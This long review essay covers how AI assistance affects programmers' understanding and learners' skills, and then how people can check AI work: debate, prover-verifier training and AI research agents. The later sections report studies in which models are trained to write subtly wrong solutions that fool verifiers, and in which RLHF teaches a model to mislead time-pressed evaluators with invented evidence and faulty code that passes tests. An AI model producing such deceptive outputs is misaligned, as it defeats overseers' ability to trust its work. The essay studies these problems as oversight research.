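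A review of 76 written sources, mostly articles by working programmers, found accounts of developers who cannot explain code they have just added, and who avoid parts of a system because they no longer trust themselves to change it. One writer says that "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation". Many writers blame the speed at which AI produces code, along with deadlines and hurried code reviews. Others think AI only worsens an old bad habit, since programmers have always copied code they did not understand.

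We can't determine from these sources how common the problem is. People who write articles about AI are more likely than most to be enthusiasts or critics, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. The number of sources peaked in the month after Storey's article, so some writers may have recognised the problem in their own work because she had named it.

Some of the writers also propose accepting a change only when a developer can explain what it does, how it could fail and why the team chose that approach. Some propose keeping each change small enough to read in one sitting, writing down the reasons for decisions, or having two developers retype a complicated piece of generated code together and discuss it. The review collects these proposals but did not test them. Naur's compiler story gives some reason to doubt that written reasons will be enough, because group B had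 plenty of them. Asking a developer to explain a change in her own words is more promising, though she may only repeat the AI's explanation. That would be harder to do if she were asked about a change that nobody has made yet.

### Developers who direct agents

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks that developers who work through AI agents still build theories of their programs. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, he describes running two or three agents at once and comparing their output with his own picture of the system. He rejects about 80% of it as a poor fit, examines the rest carefully, and uses about half of that in the program. He argues that without a theory he would accept most of the agents' work.

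Goedecke grants that his theory is less detailed than it would be if he wrote every line. But he points out that no programmer has ever understood everything. Long before AI, people wrote good programs without understanding the operating system underneath or the instructions the processor carries out. A developer may know what the main parts of a service do and how data moves between them, and leave the details of one small part to an agent.

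This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding a program requires knowing every line, but Naur never claimed that it does. Goedecke turns down a working change when it does not fit the design, and Naur's group A would have recognised what he is doing. The comparison with operating systems is less convincing, because someone understands the operating system and many people have tested it over the years, while it's possible that nobody has ever understood a part that an agent has just written.

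The rejection rate is also weak evidence by itself, because it depends on how good the agents are as well as on how much the developer understands. A developer with an excellent theory and better agents would reject much less. It matters more whether the rejections are right. Goedecke may also be drawing on years of writing code by hand. His experience suggests that a programmer can keep a theory up to date while directing agents, but not that a beginner could acquire one that way.

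Goedecke thinks that agents may build theories too, since they form hypotheses about a program, test them and sometimes find a fault before he does. He says that whether this counts as a theory matters less than whether it gives correct answers. But agents do not keep what they have worked out, so each time they start they have to reconstruct the theory from the program's text and whatever documentation they find, which Naur thought impossible. Goedecke finds that they manage well with common kinds of program but expects that they may struggle with unusual ones.

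Their success would count against Naur only if their changes fit the program's design, since group B's patches would presumably have worked too. One could test this by repeating his compiler case with an agent in place of group B. The original programmers would give it the program text and documentation, ask for an extension, and judge whether it used the structure they had built or worked around it.

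## Learning from a given solution, and overrating what one has learnt

The programmers who wrote code by hand found more of the errors in it than those who used a chatbot, largely because they remembered their own lines. Psychologists call this kind of advantage the generation effect. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named it in 1978, after experiments in which people either read a pair of words or produced the second word themselves from a rule, such as giving the opposite of "open". According to *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, people in all five experiments remembered the words they had produced better than those they had read.

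In the same year Larry Jacoby showed that people remember a word better if they have to fill in even a few of its letters. He had them either read pairs such as "foot–shoe" or fill in the gaps in "foot–sh--". *Larry Jacoby*, a survey of his early research, reports that they later recalled 57% of the words they had completed and 26% of those they had only read. If they read a pair immediately before completing it, they recalled 47%, although they had seen it twice. So the benefit seems to come more from working out the answer than from writing it down. A developer who retypes code she has just read may gain less than one who has to think of it.

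Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018) report in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* that, across 86 studies, people who produced their answers scored on average 0.4 standard deviations higher than people who read them. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of those who produced their answers would score above the readers' average. The advantage also grows with time, according to *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning*.

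But most of these experiments tested memory for words such as "shoe", which does not require understanding. The evidence on connected text is more mixed. *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?* cites an analysis by Schindler and Richter in which people who had to complete or reorder a text recalled more of it unprompted (by 0.6 standard deviations). They did no better on tasks such as choosing or verifying an answer, though that finding is based on only five results.

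### When a worked example teaches more

In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that beginners in algebra learnt more efficiently when they were given some solutions to study. Some pupils solved a series of problems, while others alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem. The second group needed much less time. Afterwards they solved new problems of the same form faster and with fewer errors, but had no such advantage on problems with a different structure. Like Nora with her digit test, they may have learnt a procedure without the reason for it.

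Chen, Sweller and colleagues explain the conflict by how much a learner has to keep in mind at once. Someone learning the foreign word for "cat" has one new thing to remember. A beginner solving 2*x* + 5 = 3 has to attend to a dozen or more symbols and relations together, and searching for a solution uses up the attention needed for learning. An experienced pupil recognises the whole equation as one item. On this account, people learn more by producing answers when the material is simple or familiar, and more from worked examples when it is complex and new.

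Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which primary school pupils learnt to read a bus timetable. Those who studied one example after another did better than those who studied an example and then solved a problem. This fits Chen and colleagues' account, but that account could too easily explain any result afterwards, because the number of things to keep in mind depends on what the learner already knows. Better evidence comes from learners whose knowledge changes during a study. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues trained trade apprentices who at first learnt more from worked examples. As they gained experience, that advantage disappeared and they began to learn more by solving problems.

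Learners also differ in what they do with an example. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded a few students thinking aloud as they studied worked problems in mechanics. The students who later solved the most problems had explained many of the steps to themselves, saying when a step would apply and which principle it followed from, and had more often noticed that they did not understand something. These students may simply have been better at physics, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues asked one group of pupils to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation and another group to read the text twice. The pupils who explained it learnt more. This agrees with the view that an explanation is a set of instructions for reasoning that the hearer still has to carry out.

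In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 166 comparisons, from 53 studies, between pupils who attempted a new kind of problem before being taught how to solve it and pupils who were taught first. Those who tried first learnt more, by 0.36 standard deviations on average and by up to 0.58 when the lessons closely followed Kapur's method, in which teachers build the instruction on the pupils' failed attempts. For children in roughly the second to fifth years of school, the results favoured teaching first.

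Pupils who try a problem before being taught how to solve it usually do not find the correct solution. The teacher gives it to them, but by then they know what their own attempts got wrong. So even where trying first helps, this does not show that learners have to produce the solution themselves.

### Trials with AI help

A chatbot lets learners choose at every step between trying a problem and receiving the answer. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment on the effects of this choice with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. After a teacher reviewed a topic, every pupil practised with a textbook and notes. Some classes also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT, and others had a tutor based on the same model that gave hints but withheld the full solution. The researchers randomly assigned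 whole classes to these conditions. The pupils then took a closed-book exam whose problems closely matched the practice problems.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than the books-only group, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Those who had practised with the tutor scored about the same as the books-only group.

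There is little evidence that pupils did worse because the chatbot misled them. It gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time, but its faulty reasoning on a practice problem did not measurably lower their scores on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic slips lowered their practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although pupils should have been able to catch simple slips. Bastani and colleagues conclude that many pupils were copying answers. The tutor withheld answers, but it also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, which the chatbot lacked. Comparing the two therefore does not isolate the effect of withholding answers.

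*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in adults after only about fifteen minutes. In the most careful of its three experiments, 585 people worked on fractions. A randomly chosen group had access to GPT-5, which had been given the solutions. After eleven problems the assistant was removed without warning, and everyone did three more. People who had had the assistant solved 71% of these and the others 77%, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. In a reading experiment with 168 people, the figures were 76% and 89%, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

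A first experiment with fractions gave a larger gap (57% against 74%), but it is less reliable. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the first twelve problems right, and people with the assistant could pass this test without being able to do fractions. The test removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but far fewer of those with the assistant, so weaker people remained in the assistant group.

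Some of the loss may be because people were less willing to try. They could skip a problem without penalty, and their pay did not depend on their answers. In each of the three experiments, those whose assistant had been taken away skipped more problems, and the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in problems solved. Some of them could perhaps have solved the problems they skipped.

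Liu and colleagues asked people in the main fractions experiment how they had used the assistant, and 61% said mainly for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for people who said they had not used it. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who said they had not used it did much better than the randomly chosen group who never had it (77%), though neither group used AI. This suggests that the non-users were more able or more determined to begin with, which three easy problems at the start may not have revealed. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

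Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a learning gain from generative AI. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchains, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half of the laboratory sessions, chosen at random, allowed AI and provided ChatGPT. All the students then took a short test without help. A week later, they took a longer, unexpected test and wrote another essay.

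Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test, or 0.28 standard deviations. This figure may be too high, because more of them than of the other students broke the rules during that test. When Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted doing so, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. The AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, a week later, when nobody broke the rules. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. The AI group's unaided essays were also somewhat better, with similar uncertainty.

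Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. About 61% of those who used it worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. The 9% is probably only six or seven people, and they chose to use it that way.

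The table gives the main differences in later scores without AI, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot against books only (Bastani and colleagues) | Yes, by class | −0.20 |
| Tutor that gave hints against books only (Bastani and colleagues) | Yes, by class | −0.01 |
| AI against no AI, fractions with a pretest (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | −0.20 |
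| AI against no AI, reading (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | −0.42 |
| Asked for answers against asked for hints (Liu and colleagues) | No | −0.30 |
| AI allowed against forbidden, a week later (Contractor and Reyes) | Yes | +0.21 |
| Worked with AI against AI forbidden, a week later (Contractor and Reyes) | No | +0.24 |
| Had AI do the work against AI forbidden, a week later (Contractor and Reyes) | No | −0.24 |

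### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that AI replaced different activities. Pupils who asked for the answer to an algebra problem skipped practising the skill that the exam tested. The undergraduates' tests mostly covered facts and ideas about their topic. Writing an essay may help people learn these, but they can also learn them by reading or from an explanation. As the dispute about testimony suggested, it is easier to teach someone a fact by telling them than to teach them an ability that way.

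Time probably mattered too. The undergraduates with AI studied for as long as the others, but spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. People working through online problems at their own pace had no reason to spend the time they saved on studying. The undergraduates also knew they would take a test without AI at the end of the session, and could win money by doing well. No experiment has varied all these conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

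The gain that Contractor and Reyes found is not unusual. They compared 14 other studies, in which learners with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average in later tests. But many of those studies used specially designed tutors, and some compared AI with other kinds of teaching. Help written by a chatbot can also work well when it is part of a lesson. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, learners who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those without help improved by about 2%.

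Experiments that randomly steer people towards different ways of using the same tool give better evidence about how to use it than comparisons of people who chose for themselves. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 in Turkey. Steering learners towards doing more of the work themselves raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four of the six and made no clear difference in the other two. In one of those two, students given written guidance pasted questions into the chatbot less often, but their exam results did not improve.

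Even in these experiments, researchers can assign people a tool or an instruction, but not how they think while using it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that a person can read hints passively or study a full answer carefully. It also describes a trial with 329 students in which those who received direct feedback were about three times as likely to revise their work as those who received only questions to reflect on. This result suggests that a tutor can withhold too much from beginners, as research on worked examples would predict, although revising is not the same as learning. In another trial, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and advised them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

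In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help. Their 124 participants arranged six objects in order from clues, and some could pay a small part of their winnings to learn the position of one object. Once the help was gone, all groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but those who had had the cheapest help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had any. Cheap help may therefore have slowed their learning without making their final answers less accurate.

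Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and few tested people much later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* mentions one with 120 participants in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. It also summarises *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which used millions of records from an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, learners spent less time on problems that a chatbot could easily solve. Their scores on later supervised tests fell, while scores on unsupervised tests rose. Nobody assigned these learners to use AI, but one would expect this contrast if many of them were using it to answer.

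### The illusion of explanatory depth

Learners could avoid some of these losses if they noticed how little they had understood. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge this in a study of 2002. They asked students at Yale to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood dozens of everyday things, such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. To make the scale clear, they first showed the students what different levels of understanding would look like for a crossbow. The procedure then went as follows:

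1. The students wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each of a few of the things works, and rated their understanding again.
2. They answered a question that depended on the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating.
3. They read an expert's explanation, and rated both how much they had known at the start and how well they understood the thing now.

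The average rating began near the middle of the scale. It fell after the students tried to write an explanation, fell again after the question, and rose after they read the expert's account. Rozenblit and Keil called the students' initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Because the ratings rose at the end, the exercise probably did not just lower the students' confidence. The fall shows that the students changed their minds, but it does not measure how inaccurate their first ratings were.

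People overrate some kinds of knowledge more than others. Rozenblit and Keil found that self-ratings fell less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and little or not at all for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. People find out fairly quickly whether they can bake biscuits, but they rarely have to explain a zip, and it is hard to tell when an explanation of one is complete. The students overrated themselves most on devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people who can see how a device works while looking at it assume they could also explain it from memory.

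In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil asked whether searching the internet has a similar effect. They asked people questions such as how a zip works. Some had to look for an explanation online, and others had to answer without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather or American history. The people who had searched rated themselves about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, although they had learnt nothing about these subjects from their searches.

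The difference between people who searched and people who did not remained when both groups read the same explanations for the same length of time, and even when searches failed to find an answer. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people who search mistake access to information for their own knowledge. In 2023 Emmaline Drew Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh again found that people who searched for explanations were more confident than people who only read them. But people who did not search but saw a list of search results before reading were just as confident as those who searched. The preview may have made the explanations feel familiar, so people may partly be mistaking familiarity for understanding.

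### Judging what one has learnt from AI

One might expect a chatbot's explanation to produce the same illusion, but a high self-rating alone cannot show that it does. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 73% of the students who prepared with a chatbot said it had greatly improved their knowledge, compared with 38% of those who used ordinary materials. These students may have judged their improvement correctly.

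In the trial in Turkey, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than pupils with only books, but they did not think they had learnt less or done worse. Those who had used the tutor rated their exam performance higher than the pupils with books rated theirs, though the two groups did about equally well. Pupils with better grades the year before gave themselves higher marks for the exam and did do better in it, so pupils seem to have had a fair idea of how strong they were at mathematics but not of how the chatbot had affected their learning. This is understandable, because no pupil could see how she would have done without it.

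The American undergraduates also failed to notice a gain. Those with AI did better on the immediate test but rated their own knowledge almost the same as the other students did. A week later, all the students tended to underrate themselves, thinking they had answered about 38% of the questions correctly when the true average was 51%.

Contractor and Reyes also asked the students how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. Students who had been allowed to use it estimated an average gain of 3 percentage points, close to the measured 3.9. Students who had not been allowed to use it expected an average gain of 25.5 points. Trying the tool and then working without it may have taught the first group how much it helped them. But the measured gain is uncertain by about four points either way, so any estimate between zero and eight would have been consistent with it. Even if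 the average estimate was accurate, individual students may have misjudged their own gains.

A teacher who watches someone work with AI can make a similar mistake. In the logic puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues used people's speed and accuracy while help was available to predict how they would do later without it. The prediction was slightly too high for people who had asked for help and slightly too low for those who had not. The error was only about 6% of what the first group later achieved, perhaps because each request revealed just one position out of six. A chatbot that supplies whole solutions could make the prediction much worse. The Turkish pupils who had used the tutor got more than twice the practice marks of the pupils with books, but did no better in the exam.

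## Checking an answer one could not have produced

People who misjudge what they have learnt from an answer can still confirm that it is right. The number 8051 is the product of two primes. Someone who looks for them by trying the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on finds on the 23rd division that 83 goes into 8051 97 times. Someone who is given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. A quicker way to find the pair is to notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), but the multiplication is just as convincing to a person who has never heard of that trick.

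The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difficulty. Cook argues that the unreliability of generative AI matters less when its answers are this easy to check.

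A check can be useful without being certain. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, gives a third matrix C. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows, or a billion when n is 1,000. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut:

1. Make a column r of n numbers by tossing a coin for each and writing 0 or 1.
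2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they agree, C has passed this trial.

Multiplying a matrix by one column takes only about n² steps, so a trial takes about 3n², or three million when n is 1,000.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but C has 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the trial catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), because the wrong entry is multiplied by 0. Two of the four possible columns r catch the error.

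If C is wrong, each trial misses the error with a probability of at most one half. The matrix D = AB − C then has at least one nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The i-th number in Dr is d × r_j + s, where s depends only on the other coin tosses. This equals s if r_j is 0 and s + d if r_j is 1. These two values are equally likely, and at most one of them can be zero because they differ. Twenty independent trials all miss the error with a probability of at most (1/2)²⁰, which is 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows, they take about 60 million steps instead of a billion.

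This probability comes from the checker's own coin tosses, so it doesn't depend on which mistakes are likely. It holds even if a dishonest person chose the error to be hard to find, as long as they could not predict the tosses. But a checker who has run all twenty trials may still not know why any entry of C has its value.

### Exact specifications and cheap tests

Both cases have an exact specification of a correct answer and a quick test of whether a given answer meets it. Proof assistants also depend on these two features. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

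John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks people infer too much from this. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* he points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that solutions are easy to check in general. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops, which anyone can do, even though no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

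A reader of his post suggested a simpler case. It is easy to multiply two primes together, but someone given only the result may be unable to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes.

She could, however, ask for the two primes as well, which would make the check easy again. Similarly, someone who wants a program that stops can insist on one with no loops or other repetition. An evaluator can often make checking easier by rejecting any answer that comes without convincing evidence. But she then also rejects correct answers that nobody can supply such evidence for.

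### The dispute about supervising AI

The question matters to people who hope to use AI systems for work they could not do themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was overconfident, because in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

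Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the same case at more length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could not have played in. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to make one. Employers spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it. If research is also easier to evaluate than to do, people could leave most of it to AI systems and concentrate on evaluating the results.

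In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth replied with his own examples of consumer goods, such as the desk, chair, refrigerator and water bottle in his house. He expects that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find faults that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers do not notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to correct them. He thinks people who delegate alignment research will have the same problem, because they do not know what to look for.

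Wentworth offers little evidence about the goods themselves, and says that testing the claim would be expensive. One reader reported the opposite experience. When he learnt more about popular products, he mostly discovered clever decisions he had overlooked. Even if Wentworth is right about his refrigerator, he presumably could not have built a better one, so judging it is still easier than making it. His examples instead count against the claim that judging is easy *enough* to rely on.

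How much checking is enough depends on what happens when a flaw gets through. Another reader argued that a meaningful chance of catching cheating is enough for delegating work. That seems right for an accountant who would have to falsify the books every month, but it is less reassuring for a single flaw that does its damage before anyone can respond.

Leike's exceptions come close to Wentworth's view. He allows that answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a hidden weakness in it, and an evaluator who doesn't know this will not check them. Leike also doubts that reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer cannot run the code because it may be malicious.

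### A bridge, an essay and a research plan

Much of a bridge design has an exact specification. A beam that spans 20 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre has to withstand a bending moment of 10 × 20² ÷ 8 = 500 kilonewton-metres. A second engineer can compare this with the strength of the chosen beam in a few minutes, though the designer may have spent months on the bridge's form. But an engineer could have confirmed every figure of this kind for the Millennium Bridge and still approved it, because the usual checks did not cover the sway that closed it. The engineers could have tested for this sway but did not know they needed to, which is the kind of failure Wentworth describes. Engineers now know to test for it, so a profession can correct such a failure.

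If an essay is meant to entertain, its success depends largely on whether the reader enjoys it, and Leike is clearly right. If it is meant to inform, the reader can look up the quotations and notice contradictions, but she can't tell from the page which inconvenient facts the writer left out. Someone who knew the subject well would notice the omissions, but could perhaps have written the essay. Readers may therefore reward a persuasive essay more than an accurate one.

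A research plan is harder still to check, because its results do not exist yet. An evaluator can check whether an experiment has enough participants to detect the expected effect, but must use judgement to decide whether the question is worth asking and whether the experiment would answer it. Even finished research is difficult to judge. *Note on something from the superalignment section* argues that bad papers have misled whole fields for years, as in psychology, where many well-known findings did not reappear when others repeated the experiments. It was objecting to a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that he needs months or years to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good.

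Leike and his critics can both cite an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers independently. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, emphasize instead that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

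These figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. Two committees that accepted that share at random would agree about 65% of the time, since 0.23² + 0.77² is about 0.65. The actual committees agreed 77% of the time, so they were responding to real differences between the papers, but only weakly. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, because two committees can overlook the same fault.

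### Debate before a weaker judge

Confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem that mathematicians accepted for eleven years. Percy Heawood then found the mistake, and others who had missed it could confirm it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposes to use this to check programs written by AI. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can more easily judge whether it is real. In his 2022 essay he reports that critiques written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws in a task that was not hard for them.

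However, a critic can miss mistakes. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to address this. Two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge, who decides which one was more truthful. Because the systems are competing, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to look at only one. The first system has to state the total of each half. If its overall total is wrong, either at least one of the half totals is wrong or they do not add up to the overall total. Its opponent points out a wrong half, and the first system has to split that half and state the totals again. After ten splits they are disagreeing about a single receipt, which the judge can read. She has not checked the other 1,023, and relies on the opponent to have done so.

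Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge who can only check supplied solutions to problems in NP could, if both debaters played perfectly, settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe the class is much larger than NP. They also tried debate on images of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge that saw only six dots of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image chose the dots.

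Experiments with people went less well at first. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that arguments for opposing answers did not help judges with limited time. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with questions about long stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong. When Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, human judges got 88% of such questions right, compared with 60% without help.

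In these experiments, the debaters could support their claims with quotations that software had confirmed were in the story. The judges therefore had an easy way to check part of what they heard, and they lacked information more than ability. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared several kinds of task, using weaker language models as judges, and debate again did better than a single adviser. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped on questions about texts the judge could not see, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics.

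Debate also has a theoretical weakness. In the receipts example, the honest system can always find the wrong half by adding it up. In a longer argument, a dishonest system might rest a false conclusion on a thousand plausible estimates, so that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty estimate. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate in which an honest system can win without doing much more computation than its opponent. Their proof assumes, roughly, that the conclusion is not too sensitive to small errors in the estimates. It is not yet known how many real arguments meet this condition.

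### Training a system to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied a case in which the checker has all the information but less ability. They noticed that when they trained a language model only to get the right answers to primary-school mathematics problems, its written solutions became difficult for people to evaluate in a limited time. So they also trained it to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. Each round had two stages:

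1. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earned a reward for solutions that were incorrect and convinced the verifier.

The sneaky role is there because a verifier that accepts everything would also accept every correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues therefore require that a checkable system produce correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and that no system of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect one. In practice they could only aim to approach this standard.

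Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool, and more of the helpful solutions were correct. People with limited time, who had no part in the training, also became better at judging the helpful solutions. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check.

The checkable model solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this shortfall a "legibility tax". People who insist on solutions they can check may therefore have to accept fewer correct ones, as the example of the program without loops suggested.

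People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. The trained system could write easily checked solutions in one role and increasingly subtle errors in the other. The method also relied on problems whose answers the researchers already knew. A solution can be legible without showing how the model found it, so Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability and say that a system can have either without the other.

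A model can learn to mislead people without anyone giving it a deceptive role. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used a common training method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the model's answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

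Training had made the model better at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers. Some of its faulty programs passed the tests the evaluators thought of, and were harder to read than those it wrote before training. The evaluators had little time and might have done better with more. But the result gives reason to doubt that a reader's approval of an essay, or a quick test of a program, will remain a good check once a system has been trained to win that approval or pass that test.

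### Judging research by AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested the evaluation of research directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on how a model for tables of data could detect new data that differ from what is expected. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then reviewed what the agents had written.

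The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned the most ambitious ideas after small tests. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful ones existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same failures.

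The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which gave them a great advantage over most people who judge research. They knew which experiments would be convincing because they had designed such experiments themselves. Kirgis and colleagues say that such a review takes experts days, which is why they could study only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study therefore shows that people can recognise poor answers to questions they have answered themselves, but not whether they would recognise a very good answer that used a method they had never considered.

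The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points the human reviewers later raised. It noted, for example, that the traits studied in the paper on personas looked hand-picked. But it listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

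Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the model may be better at judging research than at producing it, which is what Christiano and Leike would expect. They add that because both papers were bad, they can't rule out that the AI reviewers reject everything. One could test this by giving the same reviewers the original papers mixed with the agents' versions.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, who now works at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment than ever, but reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, although his team had worked on them for much of 2025. He thinks researchers can partly avoid the problem by giving AI systems work whose progress they can measure. He notes that people can still read and understand what today's models produce, and that many current methods will not work in the same way once people can no longer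 do so.

One reader of that essay objected that judgement cannot be separated from the rest of research and checked on its own. A researcher who writes measurable code still has to decide what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues support this objection. The agents' code ran and their results were reproducible, but the worst faults were in the choice of data and in what the agents took the results to prove.

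## Supervising and correcting a system whose reasoning one does not follow

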